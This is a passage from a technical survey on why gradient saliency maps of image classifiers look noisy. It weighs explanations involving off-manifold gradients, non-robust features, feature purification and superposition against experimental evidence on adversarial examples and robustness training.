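To explain the structure that ordinary score gradients do have, Srinivas and Fleuret suggested reading the scores as an implicit density model, meaning an unstated description of which images are likely for each class. Define the joint density of an image and a class as

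p(x, c) = exp(S_c(x)) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the total 1. Dividing by the sum over classes gives the ordinary softmax probabilities, so the classifier's answers are unchanged. If all classes are equally likely, p(x | c) is proportional to exp(S_c(x)), and because Z does not depend on x,

∇ log p(x | c) = ∇S_c(x).

On this reading, the gradient behind a saliency map points in the direction that would make the image more typical of the class under the implicit model. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesised that maps look structured to the extent that this model resembles the true distribution of images. Training for classification doesn't require this resemblance, because adding h changes the densities without changing the classifier's answers.

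To test the hypothesis, they trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an added objective called score matching (here "score" means the gradient of a log density). It minimises the average over real images of

Σᵢ ∂²S_c/∂xᵢ² + ½‖∇S_c‖₂².

This favours class scores that are nearly flat at real images and curve downward around them, so that real images are more probable than noisy copies. The ordinary network instead gave noisy images higher densities than real ones. For comparison, Srinivas and Fleuret trained one network to increase the second derivatives up to a cap ("anti-score-matching") and another with a penalty on the gradient's length. They then generated images of each class by gradient ascent and checked how often an independently trained network recognised them.

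| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |

Score matching and the gradient penalty also gave saliency maps that matched the objects better, while anti-score-matching gave the noisiest maps. Srinivas and Fleuret used each network's gradients to choose unimportant pixels and replaced those pixels in images for the ordinary network. The ordinary network lost less accuracy when the gradients came from the score-matched or gradient-penalised network than when they were its own.

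These results show that changing a network's training can make its saliency map less noisy, so the architecture does not determine the noise. They provide less evidence about whether the density model is the reason. The gradient penalty does not directly model the data, yet its generated images were recognised most often, which surprised Srinivas and Fleuret. A simpler explanation would be that both methods suppress responses that classification doesn't need. Srinivas and Fleuret conjectured that score matching might also make networks robust, but they left testing this to others. They also could not explain why ordinary training produces any resemblance to the data distribution.

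### Sensitivity on and off the data manifold

A geometric version of the argument makes "directions that natural images don't vary in" precise. Natural images lie near a small part of pixel space called the data manifold, which researchers usually model as a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. At an image x, the directions along this surface form its tangent space. If f is one of the network's outputs and P is the projection onto the tangent space, the gradient ∇f splits into an on-manifold part P∇f and an off-manifold part ∇f − P∇f.

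Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju call a network off-manifold robust if noise perpendicular to the manifold changes its output much less than unrestricted noise does. For random noise u with off-manifold part u_off, the measure is

ρ = E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²],

where a smaller ρ means more relative robustness. They prove that, as Gaussian noise becomes infinitely small, ρ equals the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length:

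ρ = ‖∇f − P∇f‖₂² / ‖∇f‖₂².

In the proof, small noise u with standard deviation σ changes the output by about u·∇f, which has a mean square of σ²‖∇f‖₂². Keeping only the off-manifold part of the noise gives a mean square of σ²‖∇f − P∇f‖₂². The theorem therefore translates a statement about robustness into one about the gradient. Explaining why training makes ρ large or small requires a separate argument.

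With ordinary training, even perfect knowledge of natural images wouldn't determine the gradient in the noisy directions. The Bayes optimal classifier, which gives the true probability of each class, is undefined away from the manifold because no class produces images there. Srinivas and colleagues have to assume a particular way of adding noise to the data to define this classifier's gradient. They then prove that the gradient lies along the "signal", the part of the image that carries information about the class, and is zero on distractors such as an irrelevant background.

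Penalising the gradient's length changes the incentives. Since the two parts of the gradient are perpendicular, the penalty splits into

λ‖∇f‖₂² = λ‖P∇f‖₂² + λ‖∇f − P∇f‖₂².

A network needs some on-manifold gradient to tell natural images apart, so reducing that part eventually lowers accuracy. Reducing the off-manifold part does not lower accuracy on natural images, so training with the penalty should remove it first. Without the penalty, there is no comparable pressure to remove it.

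Srinivas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 networks. They estimated the tangent space with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, then added random noise either along it (on-manifold) or perpendicular to it (off-manifold). Networks with little or no robustness training were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. As robustness training got stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. Beyond some point, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. The result held for a gradient penalty, training for randomized smoothing, and adversarial training.

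They also compared the networks' gradients with those of a diffusion model, which generates images and provides an independent estimate of ∇ log p(x | c). The similarity rose with robustness, peaked at a moderate level and then declined. In another test they added a letter "A" as a distractor to MNIST images. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and an adversarially trained one was relatively much less so. (Kim and colleagues used random patches for a similar purpose.)

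The experiments fit the argument well, though Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous theory of why robust training has this effect. Another weakness is that the autoencoder tends to drop fine texture, so texture in real photographs may count as off-manifold. Such detail can help identify the class, as Yin and colleagues showed by training networks on high frequencies alone.

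### The dimpled manifold

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) makes the stronger claim that training actively produces large off-manifold gradients because they make the images easier to separate.

They describe training in two phases. The decision boundary, the surface where the network switches between two classes, first moves very close to the whole image manifold. It then develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. A simplified score shows how this could produce adversarial examples:

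S(u, z) = g(u) + az,

where u is the position along the manifold and z is the height above it. Natural images have z = 0, so only g(u) affects their classification. The boundary lies at z = −g(u)/a. If g(u) is 1 for a cat and a is 100, moving the image by slightly more than 0.01 off the manifold changes the answer, although the nearest real image of another class may be very far away. The gradient also points almost entirely off the manifold. A typical perpendicular direction spreads small positive and negative changes over all pixels, which would explain why attacks usually look like random noise.

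In this simplified score, a large a does not harm accuracy, but it has no benefit either. Shamir and colleagues argue that it helps in practice, because a steep slope lets the boundary pass on the correct side of neighbouring images with gentler bends. They support this mainly with intuition and with small networks trained on two- and three-dimensional data, where the boundary can be seen approaching the manifold and then bending. For a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from the test images to the boundary fell during the first few epochs and then fluctuated. However, that distance was already small before training, so the boundary's approach is harder to see than in the small networks.

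Their tests on attacks are more directly relevant to noise. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, attacked ordinary networks with the multi-step method of Mądry and colleagues, and split each perturbation into on- and off-manifold parts. The off-manifold part looked like noise and was almost enough to change the answer by itself. The on-manifold part was small and had almost no effect, but it looked meaningful. When the attack turned an 8 into a 2, for example, this part began to open the loops of the 8. Attacks restricted to the manifold needed much larger perturbations than those restricted to off-manifold directions.

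The perturbation being nearly perpendicular to the manifold is only limited evidence, because a random direction would be too. If the manifold has a hundredth as many dimensions as the image has input values, about 99% of a random direction's squared length lies off the manifold. The off-manifold part of the perturbation also caused almost all of the change in the network's output, which is better evidence because it shows that the network responds strongly to changes in those directions.

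Some adversarial examples lie on the manifold. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found or generated them. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) argues that, because such examples exist, off-manifold brittleness can't be the full explanation. A defender of the dimpled manifold can reply, as earlier work cited by Shamir and colleagues does, that on-manifold examples are ordinary mistakes on unfamiliar images. If so, the theory explains only off-manifold attacks.

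### How much of image space looks like a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli measured how far a network's confident answers extend beyond natural images. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs to which it gives that class with more than 90% probability. To sample this set, they started from images of uniform random noise and followed the gradient until the network was confident enough. They then estimated the number of dimensions in which the samples vary, mainly with the participation ratio,

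d = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal directions of the samples. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, d is 10.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10, which had 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack. Natural images of a class had a ratio of about 10. An ordinary ResNet50 on ImageNet had a ratio of over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, had similarly high values even for a meaningless string of letters. Salvatore and colleagues call the gap "exponential misalignment" because volume grows exponentially with dimension.

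Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack tended to have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, but the dimension was still about 250 for the most robust networks. One network with 43.21% accuracy under attack had dimensions between about 1,400 and 3,000, depending on the class, so a network can become considerably more robust while its perceptual manifolds remain very high-dimensional. Samples were recognisable as animals only for a few classes with low dimensions in the most robust networks.

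Salvatore and colleagues explain the connection with a toy model in which the perceptual manifold is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in D-dimensional space. Each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds about 1/6 to its squared distance from a random point. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one of the size they chose. Higher-dimensional perceptual manifolds were also closer to random images in the real networks.

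The sampling method may create part of this relationship. The samples start as uniform noise, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions with a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083, in each. If a tiny step is enough to make a network confident, the samples stay almost the same as that noise and have nearly the maximum dimension. Salvatore and colleagues report variances for ordinary networks that cluster around 0.1, close to the variance of the noise. The same sensitivity can therefore produce both a short distance and a high measured dimension, without either causing the other.

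Strictly speaking, the set of images to which a network gives more than 90% probability has all 3,072 dimensions, even for robust networks. This is because the probabilities vary continuously with the image, so each image in the set is surrounded by a small region of images that also exceed 90%. The participation ratio describes how widely the samples spread, rather than the set's dimension. Still, the experiments show that an ordinary network can become confident of any class after a small change to almost any noise image, as one would expect if training had left its response to unnatural patterns largely unconstrained.

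### Attacks that work on several networks

Szegedy and colleagues found that many attacks built for one network also fool others. Such attacks should usually fail on other networks if the response to unnatural patterns is purely accidental. Shamir and colleagues list this transfer between networks as the main open problem for their model, and they hope that the common shape of the image manifold will help explain it.

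The maps measured by Woerl and colleagues suggest that gradients could be mostly specific to each network and still allow attacks to transfer, at least for small perturbations. The cosine between two networks' maps was about 0.26, so a perturbation along one network's gradient should move the other network's score about a quarter as far as one along that network's own gradient. An Imagenette picture has 49,152 input values, so a perturbation in a random direction would typically move the score only about 1/222 as far as one along the network's own gradient.

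Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks and contain no patterns from which another network could learn the classes. These examples fit the idea of arbitrary directions, but they don't show how large a part such directions play in ordinary attacks. The main rival account is that attacks exploit non-robust features, which are patterns that really predict the class. Its proponents accept in *Discussion and Author Responses* that vulnerability can also come from "bugs", such as fitting a limited sample too closely.

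The part of the gradient that independently trained networks share is harder to attribute to chance. It is also hard to attribute to the architecture, because with random weights the derivative at each pixel is as likely to be positive as negative and averages to zero across networks. Whatever remains when the gradients of trained networks are averaged must come largely from what they learned from their common training data.

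## The view that the noise shows real features the network uses

A noisy saliency map may accurately show the features a network uses, which differ from the ones people use. On this view, the scattered bright pixels mark faint patterns that help the network classify natural images, and they don't result from a flaw in the measurement or the training. This would also explain adversarial examples, because an attacker can reverse a faint pattern with an equally faint change to the image.

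### Faint weights that add up

A linear score shows how much speckle can matter. Suppose S(x) = w·x for the 150,528 input values of a 224×224 colour image. One hundred values on the object have weight 1, 150,000 others have weight +0.01 or −0.01 in no visible pattern, and the remaining 428 have weight 0. The gradient is w for every image, so the saliency map has no ripples and shows the weights exactly.

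An attacker who can change each value by ε = 1/255, one brightness step in an 8-bit image, can shift the network's output by 100 × 1/255 ≈ 0.39 through the object and by another 150,000 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.88 through the speckle. The speckle therefore accounts for 94% of the total shift, although each of its weights is a hundredth the size of an object weight.

Under a Euclidean budget, each value contributes in proportion to the square of its weight. The squares add up to 100 on the object and 15 in the speckle, so the speckle's share drops to 15/115, or 13%. The speckle can therefore account for most of the network's vulnerability or a small part of it, depending on how the attacker's changes are limited.

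The display can mislead in either direction. Without a cap, the speckle appears at 1% of full brightness, and a viewer sees a few object pixels on a background that looks black. But those pixels make up at most 0.2% of the image, so the 99th percentile falls within the speckle, at 0.01. Capping the map there gives the speckle the same brightness as the object, and the dark background turns fully bright. (If the object covered more than 1% of the pixels, the cap would be 1 and the background would stay dark.)

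So far this shows only that faint weights can dominate an attack. They could still be leftovers from initialization that don't help classify natural images. The claim that the noise shows real features needs evidence that patterns people can't see predict the class.

### Why a good classifier might have a noisy gradient

The best-known case for this claim comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Let y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average of

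min_δ y·f(x + δ)

is still positive, where δ ranges over the perturbations the attacker may use. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. Ordinary training rewards usefulness alone, so it gives a network no reason to prefer ears and tails to an equally predictive pattern that nobody can see.

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a case that can be solved exactly, in which the images of the two classes follow Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of x·Σ⁻¹μ, whose gradient with respect to the image x is Σ⁻¹μ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ amounts to dividing by the variance, which makes the gradient large in directions where images vary little.

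Suppose that images contain two independent patterns. The coarse one averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1. The fine one averages +0.01 or −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Both are equally good evidence of the class, but the classifier gives them weights of 1/1² = 1 and 0.01/0.01² = 100, so its gradient is almost entirely fine detail. Someone who saw only the coarse pattern would be right 84% of the time, while the classifier, which uses both, is right 92% of the time. An attacker can reverse the average fine pattern with a perturbation of length 0.02, which hardly affects the coarse one.

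This is close to the conjecture by Yosinski and colleagues that networks need large weights for fine patterns because those patterns are weak in photographs. In the Gaussian case, the gradient still looks like noise even though the classifier is optimal and has no pooling, rippling or leftover weight that could explain it.

Training against a Euclidean attacker replaces Σ with

Σ_r = ½Σ + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²),

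where I is the identity matrix and λ generally falls as the attacker's budget grows. This raises small variances much more than large ones, in relative terms. With λ = 100, the weight on the fine pattern in the example falls from 100 to about 0.9, while the weight on the coarse pattern only falls from 1 to 0.98. Ilyas and colleagues offer this as an explanation for an observation by Tsipras and colleagues, that robust networks have more meaningful-looking gradients.

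### Learning from images that look mislabelled

Real images don't follow Gaussian distributions, so Ilyas and colleagues also tested the idea by building new training sets. For the first pair, they recorded each CIFAR-10 training image's activations in a network's last hidden layer. They then started from a different, randomly chosen training image and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations. They gave the new image the label of the image whose activations it matched.

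When the network doing the matching was adversarially trained, they called the result the robust set. When it was ordinarily trained, they called it the non-robust set, and its images tended to look like the random starting image rather than the one that supplied the label. They trained new networks on each set and tested them on normal CIFAR-10 test images, both clean and under attack with two Euclidean budgets:

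| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack, ε = 0.25 | Attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, non-robust set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing the images alone made the network in the third row considerably more robust, even though it never saw an attack during training. Ordinary training therefore does not always produce a completely fragile network. The results also held when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to build the set, which makes it less likely that the images merely encoded the first network's weights.

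In the relabelling experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class t for each image, perturbed the image until an ordinary network classified it as t, and then labelled it t. On CIFAR-10 the perturbation had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, or about two brightness steps per input value. To a person, the resulting training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

Networks trained on these sets nevertheless did well on normal, correctly labelled test images. With t chosen at random, accuracy was 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones. In another version, t was always the next class in the list, so a network that learned from the visible object would label every dog as the class after "dog" and get nearly every test image wrong. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet.

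The perturbations therefore probably contained patterns that correlate with class t in natural photographs. This would also explain why attacks transfer between networks, since independently trained networks would learn many of the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation by training five architectures on a relabelled set made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled ordinarily trained networks of the architectures that had learned the most from this set.

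However, the test accuracy shows that the perturbations contain some useful patterns, but not how much of each perturbation is useful. If part of the original network's gradient were arbitrary, the new network could learn that part too, because it would correlate with the labels throughout the relabelled set, though learning it wouldn't help on the test images. The perturbations also came from 100 steps along the loss gradient, while a saliency map shows one gradient of a score. The experiment is strong evidence that networks use invisible features, but weaker evidence that these features make up most of the speckle in a given map.

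### Replies to Ilyas and colleagues

The journal *Distill* published several replies, including Nakkiran's construction of non-transferable attacks, mentioned earlier. Ilyas and colleagues say it supports their account, under which perturbations without useful features should not transfer.

Gabriel Goh raised a different problem, which he called robust feature leakage. A perturbation toward class t might slightly strengthen features of t that people can see, and a network trained on the relabelled images could learn from those. According to Ilyas and colleagues' summary, he found that leakage could account for a small amount of the accuracy when the labels were random. This objection is weaker for the version that relabels each image as the next class in the list, because learning from the visible features there would mostly lead the network to wrong answers.

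Goh also noted that the definition of a non-robust feature is very broad. The sum of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, meaningless one can count as both useful and non-robust, and an attack would then only need to change the meaningless part. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows this, but reply that such features could not explain their results, since a network trained on changes to the meaningless part would learn nothing about real images. This seems right as a defence of the relabelling experiment, but it doesn't rule out that such sums are common alongside the useful patterns.

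*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions the standard of usefulness and proposes "cross-paradigm usefulness", a measure of whether a feature remains useful under other kinds of training. That is a reasonable test of whether a pattern captures something general about the world. But a saliency map is supposed to explain one classifier, and that classifier could still use a pattern that is useful only for classification.

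*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, describes the exchange as a success for Ilyas and colleagues, because even sceptical groups replicated and extended their findings. It leaves open whether the features are real aspects of the world or artifacts. It also describes an experiment in which people guessed what label a computer would give to adversarial images and did well above chance on most of them, so the patterns may not always be as alien as the word "imperceptible" suggests.

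### What smoothing might hide

If the speckle marks features that the network uses, then removing it from the map makes the explanation less accurate. Ilyas and colleagues say this about the smoothness penalties of Mahendran and Vedaldi, the feature visualization methods of Olah and colleagues, and SmoothGrad. They argue that we cannot expect an explanation to be both faithful and meaningful to people while the network depends on features that people cannot see.

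Ross and Doshi-Velez argued in 2018 that smoothing a saliency map may hide real sensitivity. Their paper, *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks by Regularizing Their Input Gradients*, instead changes the network by penalizing the size of the loss gradient during training. Drucker and LeCun had introduced this idea in 1991 under the name "double backpropagation".

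The penalised networks were more robust to adversarial examples built for other networks, and their gradients were easier to interpret. When an attack fooled a penalised network, people found the mistake more reasonable. Reducing the networks' sensitivity therefore also made their maps clearer, as one would expect if the noise reflected real sensitivity.

But a network can be sensitive to features that don't help it classify, and the penalty would also remove responses that training had left undetermined. The change in accuracy gives some evidence of whether the removed responses were useful. In the experiment by Srinivas and Fleuret described earlier, a gradient penalty lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by only 1.4 percentage points. Either much of what it removed was not helping, or the network found other features that worked nearly as well.

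The penalty is closely related to adversarial training, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show. Suppose a trainer gives equal weight to clean and attacked images. To first order, an attack of size ε adds ε‖∇L‖ to the loss, where the norm is the one that matches the budget. The average of the two losses is then

½L + ½(L + ε‖∇L‖) = L + (ε/2)‖∇L‖,

which is the ordinary loss plus a gradient penalty. On CIFAR-10, small convolutional networks trained by either method had almost the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. Across these networks, the average size of the loss gradient nearly determined how often an attack of 0.5% of the pixel range succeeded.

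That last result is a problem for the claim that gradients are mostly meaningless fluctuation. The effect of a ripple does not accumulate over a longer step, so if ripples supplied most of the gradient's length, we would not expect that length to predict attacks so well. The result does not show where the gradient is large, though. The ratio of the gradient's sum of absolute values to its Euclidean length was about the same for every training method, which suggests that the penalties shrank the gradient without concentrating it on fewer input values.

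### Larger images, larger gradients

A feature-based account has more trouble with how vulnerability depends on image size. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to the number of inputs, but the square-root result that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved for untrained networks takes into account that a unit with more inputs starts with smaller weights. For a single unit with d inputs and weights of about 1/√d, the effect of a sign attack is

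ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d.

The effect would stay constant only if the weights shrank as fast as 1/d. With ε = 1/255, ε√d is about 0.22 for a 32×32 colour image and 1.74 for a 256×256 one.

To test trained networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images by copying pixels. At the largest size, each original pixel becomes a block of 64 identical pixels. A network could divide each of its old weights equally among the 64 copies, which would leave its scores and the effect of a sign attack unchanged. The trained networks did not do this, since their vulnerability grew with image size while their accuracy stayed the same.

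Copying pixels adds no new features, so the additional vulnerability can't come from patterns in the larger images. It probably comes from the network's responses to differences between pixels within a copied block, which never occur in the training images. This fits the view that training leaves some directions undetermined much better than the view that speckle is useful. Strong enough adversarial training removed the dependence on image size, and at first accuracy barely fell.

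Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that gradients were much larger on test images than on training images. The gap widened during training and was greater for larger images. They suggest that networks may return to something like their gradients at initialization away from the training images. This would matter most for new images, which are usually the ones people want saliency maps for.

Other results from the same experiments fit the feature account better. Training after the test loss had stopped improving could still raise test accuracy somewhat, but it also made the gradients and the vulnerability much larger. The last few points of accuracy may therefore depend on faint patterns. In tests on real ImageNet photographs instead of enlarged ones, adversarial training gave a much better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability on the 256×256 originals than on shrunken copies. Fine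 detail in real photographs evidently carries some information about the class, as Yin and colleagues also found in their high-frequency experiments.

### Dense mixtures and feature purification

The network's features might also be mostly sensible, with a little of everything else mixed into each. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, prove that this happens in a simplified setting. They model an image as

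x = Mz + ξ,

where the columns M₁, …, M_d of M are perpendicular patterns, z gives the strength of each pattern, and ξ is noise. Only about k of the d patterns are present in any one image. The class is the sign of w*·z, so each pattern counts a little for one class or the other. A network with one hidden layer of ReLUs learns to predict it.

After ordinary training, many of the hidden units have weights that look roughly like

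w ≈ M_j + (k/d) Σ_{i≠j} w*_i M_i,

up to constants and scaling. The first term is a clean detector for a single pattern. The sum is what Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture, a trace of all the other patterns at once.

The mixture barely responds to natural images because each contains few of the patterns. Ignoring constants and logarithms, if d = 10,000 and k = 28, an image of length 1 changes the mixture's response by at most about k/d ≈ 0.003, while a perturbation that contains a little of every pattern changes it by about k/√d ≈ 0.28 per unit of length. So a perturbation a tenth as long as the image has about ten times the effect, and it pushes many units toward the wrong answer at once.

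The mixture builds up because gradient descent takes small local steps. The direction Σ w*_i M_i is correlated with the class on average, so each step adds a bit of it to each unit. This happens even when the noise ξ is so strong that a linear classifier based on that direction would be useless. It also happens with unlimited training data and with weight decay, so overfitting is not the cause. The direction depends on the data rather than the initial weights, so the same perturbation fools independently trained networks.

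A ReLU with a suitable threshold ignores weak inputs, so in this setting an ideal thresholded network can withstand perturbations of length approaching 1/√k, or about 0.19 in the example. A linear classifier can't ignore weak inputs, and perturbations of length about 1/√d, or 0.01, are enough to fool it. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarial training gets close to the ideal network's robustness by removing the mixtures, which they call feature purification, while changing only a small fraction of the weights' total squared length.

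They report similar behaviour in real networks on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training raised a ResNet-34's accuracy under attack from 0% to over 42%, while the weights of most of its units stayed close to their earlier values. In visualizations of deeper layers, one unit showed a car mixed with other patterns before adversarial training and a cleaner car afterwards.

For a network with one hidden layer, the input gradient is a weighted sum of the weight vectors of the active units. Its saliency map would therefore show the patterns those units detect with the dense mixture laid over them. This speckle is accurate in that the network does respond to it, and it consists of patterns related to the class. Yet it has almost no effect on the network's output for natural images. Allen-Zhu and Li regard their theorem as support for Ilyas and colleagues, and they conjecture that the relabelled training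 sets work by adding such mixtures to the images. If so, a network can learn from an attack built for another network, even though the other network hardly used the attacked direction on natural images.

The proof covers only two-layer networks and this model of images. The training procedure raises the units' thresholds by hand rather than learning them. Allen-Zhu and Li note that natural images have much more structure than just sparsity, and that for some simple datasets ordinary training already gives the most robust classifier possible.

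### Superposition

The purification model has as many dimensions as patterns, so the patterns don't have to overlap. Real networks may have to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and perhaps the main one.

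Here a feature is a direction in a layer's activation space. A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, whose final layer computes 1,000 ImageNet class scores from 512 dimensions.

The drawback of overlapping feature directions is interference. If feature i is active with strength a_i, a unit that detects feature j also picks up a_i(f_i·f_j), where f_i and f_j are the two directions. Natural images activate few features at a time, so this interference stays small, and the network can learn a threshold that suppresses it. But an attacker can activate many features slightly. If 400 features each overlap with the target by 0.05 and the attacker activates each by 0.05, the interference adds up to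 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1, as much as if the target were present.

According to Gorton and Lewis, this explains why perturbations look like noise. The attack combines many features that are unrelated to each other and to the target, except that the network stores them in overlapping directions. They explain the relabelling experiment similarly, since the perturbations would still be made of features that are useful for something. They offer both explanations as theory, without testing them, and do not examine saliency maps.

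Gorton and Lewis's experiments concern robustness. They began with toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when the features are rarer in the data, so they controlled superposition by changing how rare the features were. Across 30 networks, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in the pair of networks they compared, the adversarially trained one had about half as much average interference between features as the ordinary one.

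Vulnerability didn't track superposition perfectly. It dipped where the networks stored features in opposite pairs along the same line, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict. The arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

Nobody can yet measure superposition directly in a real network, because that would require a list of its true features. Gorton and Lewis instead used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. They reasoned that this should be harder when more features overlap. The more robust a ResNet18 was, the more accurately the autoencoders rebuilt its activations. In the last stage of the network, a multi-step attack raised the average number of active dictionary entries from 126 to 351, while a single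 sign step raised it only to 128.

Both measurements have other possible explanations. An autoencoder trained on ordinary activations might need more entries to describe any unusual activation, whether or not interference produced it. A robust network might be easier to rebuild because it has fewer features. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they relied on proxies and could not change superposition in a real network to test the effect on its robustness, so they can't say how much of the vulnerability superposition causes.

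*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes a mechanism that combines this account with the one from Ilyas and colleagues: adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store, so they overlap less. In its experiments, adversarially trained models consistently dropped more features than ordinary ones, and the dropped features had interfered with other features more than the remaining ones had. If this is right, the reduced superposition in robust networks may be partly a result of dropping non-robust features, as well as a cause of the networks' robustness.

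## Does the network depend on the pixels that look like noise?

Removing the pixels that look like noise should hurt a classifier's performance if the noise marks real features, but should make little difference if the noise comes from the measurement or the architecture. Researchers have run several experiments of this kind, but they have not all used "depend" in the same sense.

### Sensitive, needed or informative

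A network is sensitive to a pixel if a tiny change there alters a class score. It needs the pixel if removing it alters the answer. And a pixel is informative if it helps to predict the class, whether or not this particular network uses it. A classifier with four pixels is enough to separate these properties. Suppose the class is +1 or −1, and the network answers with the sign of

S = a + b + d − 5.

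| Pixel | Value in the data | Sensitive? | Needed (when set to 0)? | Informative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | +1 or −1, same as the class | Yes | Yes, S becomes 0 | Yes |
| b | Always 0 | Yes | No | No |
| c | A copy of a | No | No | Yes |
| d | Always 5 | Yes | Yes, S is always negative | No |

The derivative is 1 for a, b and d, so an attacker who can change each pixel by slightly more than 1/3 can reverse the answer. An attacker who could change only a would have to change it by more than 1. The two useless pixels therefore make the network much easier to attack.

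Pixel d also shows a weakness of removal tests, whose results can depend on the replacement value. Setting the pixel to 0 ruins the classifier, but setting it to its average value, 5, changes nothing. And a network can depend on a pixel without being sensitive to it, as the earlier example of a saturated score showed.

### A patch that cannot matter

Kim and colleagues tested whether saliency maps can be bright on pixels that are certainly uninformative. They replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same 10×10 patch of random values and trained a convolutional network. Its accuracy hardly changed, but its saliency maps were not zero on the patch, even on the 8×8 pixels nearest the corner, which no first-layer filter combines with the rest of the image. Kim and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can be "untruthful", though they cautioned that not all noise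 is necessarily of this kind.

The experiment shows that a saliency map can highlight uninformative pixels. The map may still be accurate, because the gradient measures sensitivity and the network may well be sensitive to the patch. An attacker could change those 300 input values to move the score, as with pixels b and d above.

Training puts little pressure on the network to lose this sensitivity. In a linear classifier, if the patch never varied, training could change the 300 patch weights in only one direction. Their components in all other directions would be leftovers of the kind described earlier. A convolutional network also applies the same filters everywhere, so filters learned for wings and wheels will respond to the patch too. If the patch had varied randomly between images, it would have disturbed the scores during training, which would have put more pressure on the network to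 ignore it.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues outlined the objects in 100 correctly classified images. They blanked the network's internal activations in random order, either on the object or on the background, and measured the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. Blanking activations on the object reduced this gap more, so the network depended more on the object than on the background.

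The background may still matter a lot to an attacker. Blanking activations in random order has helpful and harmful effects that partly cancel, whereas an attacker chooses every change to push the network's output in the same direction. This is how the faint speckle in the previous section's linear example could dominate an ℓ∞ attack.

### RectGrad

Kim and colleagues attribute the noise to irrelevant features that pass through ReLUs. If a background feature gives a ReLU a positive input, the gradient can flow back through it, however little the feature contributes to the answer. The backward pass multiplies gradients layer by layer, so a background gradient that is weak near the output can be strong by the time it reaches the pixels. In the network activations they examined, background features seemed to pass through the ReLUs about as often as object features, but they left a proper count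 to later work.

Their method, RectGrad, blocks the gradient wherever a unit contributes too little. Let a be a unit's activation and R the gradient that arrives at it from the layer above. The ordinary backward pass lets R through if a > 0. RectGrad lets it through only if

a·R > τ,

where τ is a high percentile of these products in the layer, usually the 98th. For instance, a unit with activation 2 and gradient 10 contributes 20 to the score, while one with activation 0 and gradient 1,000 contributes nothing. At the end RectGrad multiplies the gradient by the pixel values and drops negative results.

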